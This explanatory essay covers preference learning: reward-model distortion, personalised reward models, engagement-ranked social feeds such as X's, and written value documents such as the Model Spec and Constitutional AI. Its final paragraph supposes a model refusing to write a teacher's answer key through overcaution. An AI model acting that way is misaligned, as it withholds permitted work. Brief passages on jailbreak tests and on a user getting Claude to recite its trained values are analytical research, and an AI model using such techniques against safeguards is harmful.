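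One test of the idea used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard raters had used. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the content of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half alone, 77% for the harmlessness half, and only 53% for the two together. The drop correctly indicated that the data lacked important information about the standard behind each judgment.

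They then tested jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful output, by checking how often the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time, and the version with evenly spaced scores did so 32.1% of the time. When the researchers ranked replies by the pessimistic end of each distribution (its lowest 1%), the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about replies with a wide spread of scores, since learning the spread did not help by itself. The test covered only the reward model's scores, not a chatbot trained on them.

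The formula also assumes that the scores of two responses are independent. In the exam case they are not, because raters who value the answers highly value the explanation less. An assistant can infer from a spread in scores that people disagree, but not which kind of person it is talking to.

### How much average utility can be lost

The example with strong and weak preferences assumed that raters always pick what they value more. Real raters are less consistent, which helps the score reflect how strong their preferences are, because someone who is nearly indifferent chooses almost at random while someone who cares a lot chooses consistently. Suppose raters with the same utilities follow a Bradley-Terry model with *β* = 1. Members of the majority pick answers only 52% of the time, and members of the minority pick explanation 73% of the time. Explanation gets 58% of all choices, so the fitted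 score agrees with average utility. Answers scores higher only if *β* is above about 16, where raters follow even a preference of 0.1 in five choices out of six.

Gölz and colleagues use this kind of model to calculate how far training can fall short of the best possible result. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

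The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model based on her own utilities, with the same *β* for all raters. The main results also assume unlimited comparisons and treat one prompt at a time, as if training could produce any mix of answers to it. These assumptions favour the training methods in some ways, since real developers have limited data and their models have to generalise from one prompt to another.

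Even so, some loss is unavoidable. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D*(*β*) = (*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

This is 1.08 at *β* = 1 and 2.53 at *β* = 5, and for larger *β* it is close to *β*/2. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The majority place a tiny value on every other answer and none on that one. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every pair splits 50–50, which means no method can tell from the data which answer the minority cares about. That answer still has the highest average utility, because choice probabilities rise more slowly than utility does, so someone who cares ten times as much about an answer is less than ten times as likely to choose it.

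Ordinary reward modelling can do worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model, distortion is at most *D*(*β*)², or about 6.4 at *β* = 5. For large *β*, the worst-case distortion is at least about *β*, twice the minimum. If the trained model must stay close to the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with *β*.

The proof of the exponential result uses three answers. Most people like C best and A slightly, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C, so their scores depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Because of the minority, B can beat C slightly more often than A does, which gives B the higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C, the trained model will still rarely produce it, and will favor B over A. The example requires a large mismatch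 between the answers raters compared and the answers the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of assigning scores. It achieves the minimum *D*(*β*), the best possible guarantee, with or without the limit on movement, but it doesn't recover information that the comparisons lack. With the strong and weak preferences above and *β* = 20, NLHF would still choose answers over explanation when free to pick either, because answers gets 53% of the choices.

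The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' choices. In the worst case, when *β* is large, another model on the list could be about *β* times as useful on average as the top-ranked one, and the gap could be even larger for some ways of choosing which models to pair. Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often such gaps occur.

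### Giving each person their own scores

Much of the trouble comes from pooling people who disagree, so the main remedy is to model them separately. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which users split 51 to 49. An assistant that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that alternates in proportion to the split disappoints every user about half the time. An assistant that knows which user it is talking to can do better than either. To train one, a developer needs comparisons that carry an anonymous label for each rater.

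Poddar and colleagues do this with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes directly. Here it is a short list of numbers, *z*, that summarises one person's tastes. A network called the encoder takes several of her past comparisons and estimates which values of *z* are likely. The reward model then scores each answer given that *z*:

P(X beats Y | *z*) = σ(*r*(X, *z*) − *r*(Y, *z*))

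The researchers train both networks together to predict people's choices. A penalty keeps the encoder's estimates close to a standard distribution, which discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help the predictions. A new user would answer about two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the system would infer the user's *z* from the answers.

In their main language test, Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. They kept only the comparisons on which the two disagreed. A single Bradley-Terry model predicted choices no better than chance, at 49.8%, while their model reached 74.7%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. These results show that the method can separate users with clearly different criteria, but they are weaker evidence of how well it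 would work for real users, whose tastes overlap and who may apply different criteria to different questions.

The scores also lacked a common unit, so those for different values of *z* came out on very different scales, which made it hard to train one language model on all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with the probability that the answer beats a typical alternative for that user, which is in effect a Borda count for one person. This puts everyone's scores between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make strength of preference comparable between people, because someone with mild but consistent tastes can have scores across the whole range.

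The method of Barreto and colleagues has a simpler structure. They assume that everyone judges answers by the same set of features and differs only in how much weight each feature gets:

*r*ₕ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ₕ₁ φ₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*ₕ₂ φ₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₕd φd(*x*, *y*)

Each φ is a feature of the answer, and each *w*ₕ is the weight that person *h* gives it. During training, the system learns both from many raters' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights. This last step is an ordinary logistic regression, which works reliably with little data.

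The main experiments used synthetic raters who liked or disliked each of 13 computable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The system wasn't given this list and had to learn its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model did no better than using no personal weights. So the system may need information about who chose what while it is learning its features, rather than afterwards.

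Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about what current assistants could infer. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues simulated users with existing reward models, each of which reflects the pooled choices of real people. With 50 comparisons for each new simulated user, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

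Their theory also implies that if the number of raters stays fixed, some error remains however many comparisons each one supplies. For a given budget, the error bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater. Developers cannot use a new rater every time, because estimating a person's weights takes several comparisons from that person. But the result does suggest using more raters, with fewer comparisons from each.

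There is less evidence from real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum. Each question is chosen to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights, so 10 to 20 questions are enough. Human users preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time in the paper's test.

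A developer may not need a separate model of each person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and relies on groups, which may overlap, that the developer names in advance. The algorithm keeps a preferred mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for all of a user's groups. They prove that the guarantee *D*(*β*) holds for every group at once, and that distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite answer that the model is free to give.

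The researchers tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, their method had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better than NLHF for that group, because learning one answer for everybody had improved the overall average while making several groups worse off. If group membership doesn't help predict taste, the method's worst case is no better than before. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved part of the data.

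### What personal scores leave unexplained

Shenfeld and colleagues note that the same scores can be split into features and weights in more than one way. This makes it hard to read a person's weights as a list of what she values, although Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use. Suppose an explanation scores 2 for teaching and 1 for saving time, and a student gives these features weights of 3 and 1, for a total of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. A system could instead store the sum of the two features, which is 3, and their difference, which is 1, with weights of 2 and 1. The total is still 7, and the two methods give the same total for every other answer too. The data therefore cannot show whether the student cares about teaching or about some unnamed mixture of the two features. A developer who wants to read the weights would have to fix the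 meaning of the features in advance, for example by scoring answers on named attributes.

Personal scores also leave out the reasons for people's choices. Two students who don't cheat, one because she wants to learn and the other because she fears getting caught, could still receive identical weights unless someone asked what they would do in an exam that nobody checks.

Another question is whether an assistant should give each person what her score favours, since students who prefer the exam answers would then get them. Machine Learning from Human Preferences raises a similar problem with its conference assistant. If the assistant adapts to a reviewer who writes harsh reviews, it will help him write them more consistently, and the people whose papers he reviews will suffer. The course separates preferences about one's own outcomes from preferences about what happens to other people, and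 argues that the second kind may need limits. A comparison does not record which kind it expresses, so an assistant that follows a personal score will act on both.

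## Turning clicks and viewing time into a feed

Recommender systems have scored content separately for each person for years. They don't need paid raters, because users supply new evidence whenever they scroll, but they have to work at an enormous scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, an overview of the field, estimates that Twitter's roughly 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, while each user reads only a few hundred. It also says that a platform's broad goal of keeping users entertained doesn't help it decide which post to show to which user right now, so platforms use predicted engagement to make that choice.

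### Vectors for people and posts

No system can study hundreds of millions of posts afresh each time someone opens an app. A recommender therefore stores each user and each post as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and multiplies the lists together:

match = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *u* is the user's vector and *v* is the post's. If the user's vector is (2, 1), a post at (1, 0) has a match of 2 and a post at (0.5, 1.5) has a match of 2.5. During training, the system adjusts the vectors until the posts a user engaged with have higher matches than the posts the user ignored.

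Nobody decides what each number means. One might roughly track an interest in politics and another a taste for long videos, but different sets of numbers can produce the same matches, as with the personal weights used for assistants. Users with similar histories end up with similar vectors, so a few clicks are enough to place a new user near people who clicked on the same things. A user who enjoys arguing and one who regrets it also get nearly the same vector if they reply to the same posts.

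### The system behind X's feed

The best public example is X, formerly Twitter. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes it as the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code. According to the description released with X's May 2026 code (X, 2026), the "For You" feed draws candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. To search the rest of the platform, one network turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector, another turns each post into a vector, and the system retrieves the posts whose vectors best match the user's.

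After filtering out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors, the system passes the candidates to a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The transformer takes in the user's recent actions and a candidate post, and predicts the probability of each of fifteen actions: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering, following the author, marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights on actions such as blocking and reporting. Later steps lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

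X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, that is, every property of a post that an engineer decided to compute. The transformer now learns relevance from engagement histories alone. But someone still has to set the weights that determine what counts as "relevant". Only the "not interested" signal comes close to a user telling the system what she wants.

The transformer also scores each post without access to the other candidates. X says this keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. But some of what people want from a feed depends on the combination of posts. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that its participants, young adults who use social media, judged feeds as a whole, for example by whether a feed balanced different perspectives. Lowering the scores of repeated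 authors helps with variety, but posts by different authors can still make the same argument.

X published a much larger release in August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release includes the parameters for weighing different signals, but not the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules. According to Social Media Today, copying a post's link counts for about 20 points, or 40 times as much as a like. A reply, a quote or a share by direct message counts for about 5 points, or about ten times as much as a like.

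These figures may change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written about an earlier release in 2023, warned that platforms often change their weights and noted that Twitter had already updated its published file once. According to X's account in ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers have trained and run the new scoring system. This helps them check how the system behaves, but it doesn't explain why X counts copying a link as much as 40 likes.

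### One set of predictions, two feeds

Counting one reply as much as ten likes is enough to change what the user from the earlier example sees. Suppose the system predicts the following chances that she will like or reply to her friend's news (A), the angry political post (B) and the tutorial (C). The numbers are invented, and the formula uses only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts for 10 | Score if a reply counts for 1 |
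|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's news | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B: angry post | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| C: tutorial | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

If a like always counts for 1, B ranks above A when the reply weight *w* exceeds about 1.54, the value at which 0.30 + 0.02*w* = 0.10 + 0.15*w*.

More data might refine the estimate from 0.15 to 0.148, but it would not show which weight is right, because the records don't show whether a reply expresses something the user values. A developer could choose the weights that best predict some other outcome, such as whether she returns next week, but would then have to decide that returning is what matters.

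X recently made a decision of this kind. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that its reply predictor had been the largest cause of users seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. The company therefore gave the predictor a "15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude (404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). If the boost multiplies the reply term by 15, A's score in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.30 + 15 × 10 × 0.02 = 3.30, and the friend's news goes to the top. Nobody outside X has checked Bier's claim about the effect. The engineers had to add the distinction between replying to a friend and replying to a stranger themselves, because they could not have learned from the count of replies that it mattered to users.

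### Impulse and reflection

Economists usually trust revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, over stated preferences, which people report, because people can claim a preference without acting on it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan developed a model of why behaviour on a platform can be a misleading guide to what users want. In the model, users have inconsistent preferences. An impulsive "system 1" can keep a user scrolling, while a reflective "system 2" cares about what she gets out of her time and decides whether she uses the platform at all.

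In a simplified version with invented numbers, the user opens the app to read her friend's news, which is worth 10 to her. Each extra post she views lowers the value of the visit by 1 because of the time she loses. After each post, she has a probability *p* of impulsively viewing another, so she views *p*/(1 − *p*) extra posts on average. At *p* = 0.5 she views 1 extra post and the visit is worth 9 to her. At *p* = 0.8 she views 4 and the visit is worth 6, and at *p* = 0.9 she views 9 and it is worth 1. Making the feed harder to leave raises *p*, so the platform sees viewing rise at each of these steps. At *p* = 0.95 she would view 19 extra posts and the visit would be worth −9, so she deletes the app and her viewing falls to zero.

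In their fuller model, Kleinberg and his co-authors find that users can spend a long time on a platform and get little from it, and that engagement can climb steadily until people abruptly quit. But in the same model, if more of a user's friends start to post, she stays longer and is better off. The platform's log would show the same rise in viewing whether or not she benefited, so even a platform that wanted only to benefit its users could misread it.

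One might hope to learn a person's impulses along with her aims, and then subtract the impulses. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which the reversed signs in the choice formula illustrated, rules this out if behaviour is the only evidence. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate it in terms of information:

H(*R*, *p*) > H(*π*)

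*R* stands for what a person wants, *p* for the way she turns wants into decisions (not the probability in the last example), and *π* for what she does in each situation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *R* and *p* together determine *π*, but different pairs of *R* and *p* can produce the same *π*. Gorman and Armstrong use the term "normative assumptions" for what a designer adds in order to infer *R* and *p* from *π*. Many are so obvious that nobody would think to state them, for instance that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry and not enjoying herself. In a feed, a similar assumption might be that an insulting reply doesn't mean the person wants more posts of the same kind.

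Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a recommender that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and is designed to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features, such as genre, that may match the user's preferences, and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit her irrationalities. The chance that she finishes it is exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²), where Δ*R* is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ*p* is the distance between its exploitative features and her irrationalities. She benefits only from a good match with her preferences.

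Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with about 46% for a system that always picked the video the user would most prefer. But the first system left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of −2.4, while the second gave them about +3. A third system, which began with no knowledge of the user, behaved more like the first as it learned from what the user watched.

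The negative figure depends on an assumption about how good the user's alternatives are. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100Δ*R*² to her, and doing something else is worth 0. If the 10 were 14, the 77% system would also leave her slightly better off than doing something else, though still worse off than with the other system. The simulation therefore can't show whether real feeds harm people. It does show how a recommender could learn to exploit weaknesses without having a label for them, because exploiting them gets more videos watched.

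### An audit of Twitter's feed

To find out whether a real feed departs from what its users want, researchers need to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two lists separates the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow.

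Participants then read the tweets in random order, with the lists mostly mixed together. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt. If the tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

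In the study's preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the size of each effect in standard deviations of the outcomes in the chronological list.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
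| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Reader's feelings about her own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

The effect on anger is fairly large and the effects on readers' attitudes are small, though a feed can repeat a small effect many times a day. These results are unlikely to be flukes, because 26 outcomes were tested and every significant result survived a correction for the number of tests. Using labels from the language model GPT-4 in place of readers' own judgements gave similar results. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms select rankings that bring users back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

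When asked, users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking selected, even though Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with that ranking than with the newest tweets first. Without this evidence of what users preferred, one could argue that people wanted angrier tweets and had no way to ask for them.

As a further exploration, Milli and colleagues built a third list from the collected tweets that each user said she valued most. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility towards political opponents than the engagement ranking. The cost was that it might reinforce people's existing views, because users may prefer tweets they already agree with. Nobody used the third list as a feed, and it could draw only on the twenty or so tweets already collected for each person. It therefore shows which tweets people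 would pick out of that set, and leaves open how they, or the people who write tweets, would behave if Twitter ranked everything this way. (Field experiments, in which researchers change what people see on a live platform, are better suited to that question.)

The participants were American crowd workers who used Chrome, and X has since replaced the ranking system studied. A newer audit by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, supports the main finding with different measurements. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X stated how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model scored the values expressed in posts. The researchers compared each user's ranking of the values with the values in their feed, using a correlation from −1 (opposite rankings)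 to 1 (identical rankings).

Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. In a related experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that feeds ranked by users' chosen values were uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

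Epstein and colleagues also measured how strongly users' actions correlated with their values. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.25 for likes. For reposts, they were 0.28 for Republicans and 0.41 for Democrats. For replies, they were close to zero, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Yet X's ranking was known to weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people often reply to posts that offend them, this weighting would bring them more offensive posts, which would draw more replies.

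This explanation is plausible and fits what Bier said about angry replies, but the evidence for it is limited. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded actions. If that share holds for the 961 actions in the analysis, the result for replies is based on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the proposed loop still needs a causal test.

### Naming, measuring and adjusting

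Platforms have tried for years to correct rankings based on engagement. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reviewed many of these attempts and found that they followed the same three steps. Designers name a concept they want more or less of, find a way to measure it, and adjust the ranking to change how often it appears.

Clickbait was an early problem for recommenders that maximised clicks, because they rewarded misleading headlines. Designers named the problem and looked for signs of it. Yahoo and Facebook measured how long people stayed on a page before returning to the recommendations, and Facebook also measured the ratio of clicks to shares. These measures proved too crude, so most large platforms moved to models trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Designers can add such a model's output as a training objective, use it to favour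 launching changes that reduce clickbait, and use it to move clickbait down the feed or remove it.

Information about what users value can be lost as early as the naming step. Someone has to notice a problem before it gets a name, and Stray and colleagues observe that designers mostly notice problems that affect them and their social circles. Clickbait annoys nearly everyone, so it got a name early. Suppose a user who joined for her friends gradually stops using the platform because she no longer sees their news. She may never complain, and if she did, her complaint would not fit an existing category. Adding a new concept can also take months or years of research, labelling and training.

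Facebook came closer to this user's concern in 2017 and 2018, when it changed several of its systems to consider "meaningful social interactions" as a stand-in for well-being. The effect of such a change depends on what counts as an interaction. If engineers counted every reply, the feed would again favor the angry post. As of 2021, Facebook had published nothing about whether the change improved anyone's well-being.

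A different loss in measurement occurred at Spotify, which defined a playlist as "fair" if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. This is sensible in a market where a few stars get most of the attention, but a listener or musician might also think fairness requires something for artists from a neglected region, or for those who depend on streaming for their income. A playlist can meet Spotify's definition without helping either group, and anyone who later looks only at the fairness score won't know that these other ideas were discussed.

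At the adjustment step, the measured concept becomes one term in a sum and has to compete with the others. Suppose the platform asks some users whether they want to see more posts like the one in front of them, and trains a model to predict a "yes". The model predicts 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. With a reply still counting for 10, the scores are

A: 0.50 + 0.8*s*  B: 1.60 + 0.2*s*  C: 0.25 + 0.6*s*

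where *s* is the weight on the survey. At *s* = 1 the angry post still leads, with 1.80 against 1.30 for A. The friend's news overtakes it only when *s* exceeds about 1.83. So a company can truthfully announce that it uses surveys in its ranking while the surveys leave the top of the feed as it was. The answers themselves can't settle what *s* should be, any more than the likes and replies could settle their own weights.

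Scarce data makes this worse. Milli and colleagues point out that survey answers are much rarer than engagement and so harder to predict. A cautious model trained on few answers will keep its predictions close to the average. If it predicts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the weight needed to put A first rises from 1.83 to 5.5, even though the user's opinion of the posts hasn't changed.

Adjusting one measure can also create a new problem. For example, Stray and colleagues write that replacing clicks with time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

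### Surveys, controls and retention

Surveys remain the most direct fix. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms discussed signals other than engagement. The group agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, that the answers usually correlate with measures of a platform's integrity, and that using them can improve retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. If so, the commercial case against asking people what they want is weaker than it looks. But this is a consensus among insiders, and some surveys may have made no difference to retention. Critics also complain that engagement still dominates the rankings of platforms that use surveys.

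Survey answers have biases of their own. People may give the answer they think the questioner wants, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Their answers also may not predict what they do. Netflix built its early recommendations around users' ratings of DVDs, but according to Gorman and Armstrong, it found revealed preferences more useful for its business and moved to engagement and eventually retention.

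The wording of a question matters too. If a user says she wants more tweets "like" a friend's joke about the election, she may mean more from that friend, more jokes or more about the election. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, participants clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts an ideal feed would put first, but some of their choices reflected concerns about what other people should see. A system that records those concerns as personal tastes misinterprets them, because they are views about public life.

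Explicit controls, such as a "not interested" button, let users correct the feed without waiting for a survey. X's published list of predictions includes this button, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, so a user could improve her feed by spending a little time on it. But Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users with such controls often struggled to make recommendations match what they said they wanted. A button press also conveys very little information. In *Who doesn't like dinosaurs?*, Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi describe a general trade-off between the effort a control requires and how much information it provides. They report that better-designed questions for new users made recommendations more accurate while keeping the effort low. Controls that accept instructions in plain language would provide even more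 information.

Measuring retention requires no extra effort from users, and it has some theoretical support. In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, the reflective side of a person decides whether she comes back, so her return is better evidence of value than her scrolling. Some researchers have built recommenders on this idea, using the timing of users' returns to judge whether recommendations serve their considered preferences. In the simplified example, though, the user's visits were worth 9, then 6, then 1, and she returned every time. Her retention did not change until the value of a visit fell below zero, and by then the platform had lost her. Across millions of users with different breaking points, average retention would fall more gradually and give some warning. But people also return out of habit, or because their friends are only on that platform, and a platform that relies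 on retention would count them as satisfied.

Stray and colleagues suggest another option, which is to show a user a summary of her recommendations and activity over the past month, give her time to reflect, and then ask how well it matches her goals. Her answer would reflect her regret the next morning about replies she wrote in the evening, and it would let her judge the feed as a whole. But it would give the system only one rating for perhaps thousands of posts. If the rating is low, the system still has to work out whether the angry posts, the lack of posts from friends or the hours she spent caused it.

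## Writing values down as text

A user who rates her month on a platform as poor could explain why if the system accepted text. "More news from friends and fewer arguments" takes seconds to write and contains more information than a low score. Similarly, developers can write down a rule for when an assistant should help a student with an exam, and the reason for it, rather than relying on thousands of comparisons to convey it. In both cases, a language model usually has to work out what the words require in a particular situation, and it may interpret them differently from the writer.

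### From a principle to training data

A developer can put a principle in a model's prompt or use it to produce training data. The second approach became well known through Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. A language model drafted a reply, criticised the draft against a principle and then revised it. The researchers used the revised replies for supervised fine-tuning. Next, a model picked which of two replies better fitted a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices instead of on human comparisons.

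The original work dealt mainly with harmful requests, but the exam case follows the same steps. The model drafts a list of answers, criticises the draft because the student would learn nothing from it, and revises it to explain the concepts. If the model had taken "helpful" to mean "gives people what they ask for", it would have left the draft unchanged. The training data would then have favoured exam answers, and nobody could have told from the data that the developer meant something else.

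Anthropic has used such techniques since 2023, and its method has changed considerably. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, its model Claude now uses the constitution to write training data, including material that helps it learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, replies that fit it, and rankings of possible replies. Claude therefore trains on the text as well as on behaviour based on it.

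*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that before Anthropic published the constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in its prompt. Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. The published version is over 35,000 tokens long. Reciting the text is evidence that the model has stored it, but not that the model follows it.

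### What the current documents contain

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from three goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's legal position and reputation. Because these can conflict, OpenAI gives the model a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, so the model should refuse to help with a bomb. The policy against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally agree when a user asks for a humorous roasting.

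Defaults also vary in how easily a user can change them. The model can pick up a preferred tone from context, but it should depart from its default of objectivity only if the user explicitly asks.

The chain of command settles some versions of the exam case. If a school runs the assistant and instructs it not to answer assessed questions, that instruction outranks the student's request, so the case can be settled without deciding what "helpful" means. A general-purpose chat app may have no such instruction, so the model needs other guidance.

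Some of that guidance comes from lists of considerations to weigh. For actions with side effects, for instance, the model should avoid irreversible steps and keep its actions proportionate to the task. The rest comes from short examples of borderline cases, usually with one acceptable reply and one unacceptable one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first makes the user justify the business ethically. The example resolves an ambiguity in "helpful" that a longer definition might have left.

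OpenAI writes its document mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, who can use it to judge whether a surprising reply is a fault. Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. Anthropic also makes training data from it, so a change of wording could affect Claude's behaviour in unplanned ways.

### The objection that text has no fixed structure

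Edelman and colleagues accept that people naturally express values in language, but argue that text alone gives a model no reliable basis for reasoning about them. "Be helpful to users" doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the model has to reinterpret it for each exam-related request and may do so inconsistently. They compare this to programming in a language without types, where nothing stops a programmer from adding a date to a name. Letting the model ask follow-up questions only postpones the problem, because it still has no standard for judging when it has understood someone's values.

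Text can also include things that aren't values. People asked what they care about sometimes give slogans such as "Family Values". A slogan may sum up a considered position on child welfare or only signal loyalty to a political side, and the wording doesn't show which. Public consultations can also produce principles too vague to apply, such as "The AI should be fun".

Their remaining complaint is that adding a principle to fix one problem can create another. If an assistant gives dangerous advice and the developer adds "but be safe", the assistant might then refuse all medical questions. A developer who knows how a model behaves under principles A and B still doesn't know how it will behave under A, B and C. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. A document with 20 principles has 190 pairs that could conflict, and a twenty-first adds 20 new pairs and 190 new groups of three.

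### How far longer documents answer it

OpenAI agrees with much of this. In explaining its Model Spec, it says that "be helpful and safe" isn't a sufficient instruction, because intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. It therefore writes more text, adding priorities, reasons and worked examples. For instance, when honesty conflicts with warmth, the assistant should be polite but avoid white lies that could amount to flattery against the user's interest.

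Ranking rules by priority reduces the number of conflicts that need individual rulings. If a hard rule always beats a default, nobody has to consider each pair separately. But a ranking helps only after the model has recognised a conflict. For example, it doesn't determine whether a hint that gives away half the answer counts as answering an exam question.

Edelman and colleagues exclude law from their criticism because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpretation. OpenAI likewise compares the Model Spec to a constitution together with case law. By that standard, the Model Spec seems much closer to law than to a slogan, although Edelman and colleagues list it as an example of values-as-text. The comparison with case law is weaker once the model is in use, because a court's published ruling guides later courts, while a model's reply to one student sets no precedent for the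 next unless a developer notices it and adds it to the document or the training data.

The objection therefore seems right about short principles but only partly right about these documents. A trained model may still not follow the document as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn to give the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model trained on the exam case might learn to withhold answers whenever the word "exam" appears, and then refuse to write an answer key for a teacher.

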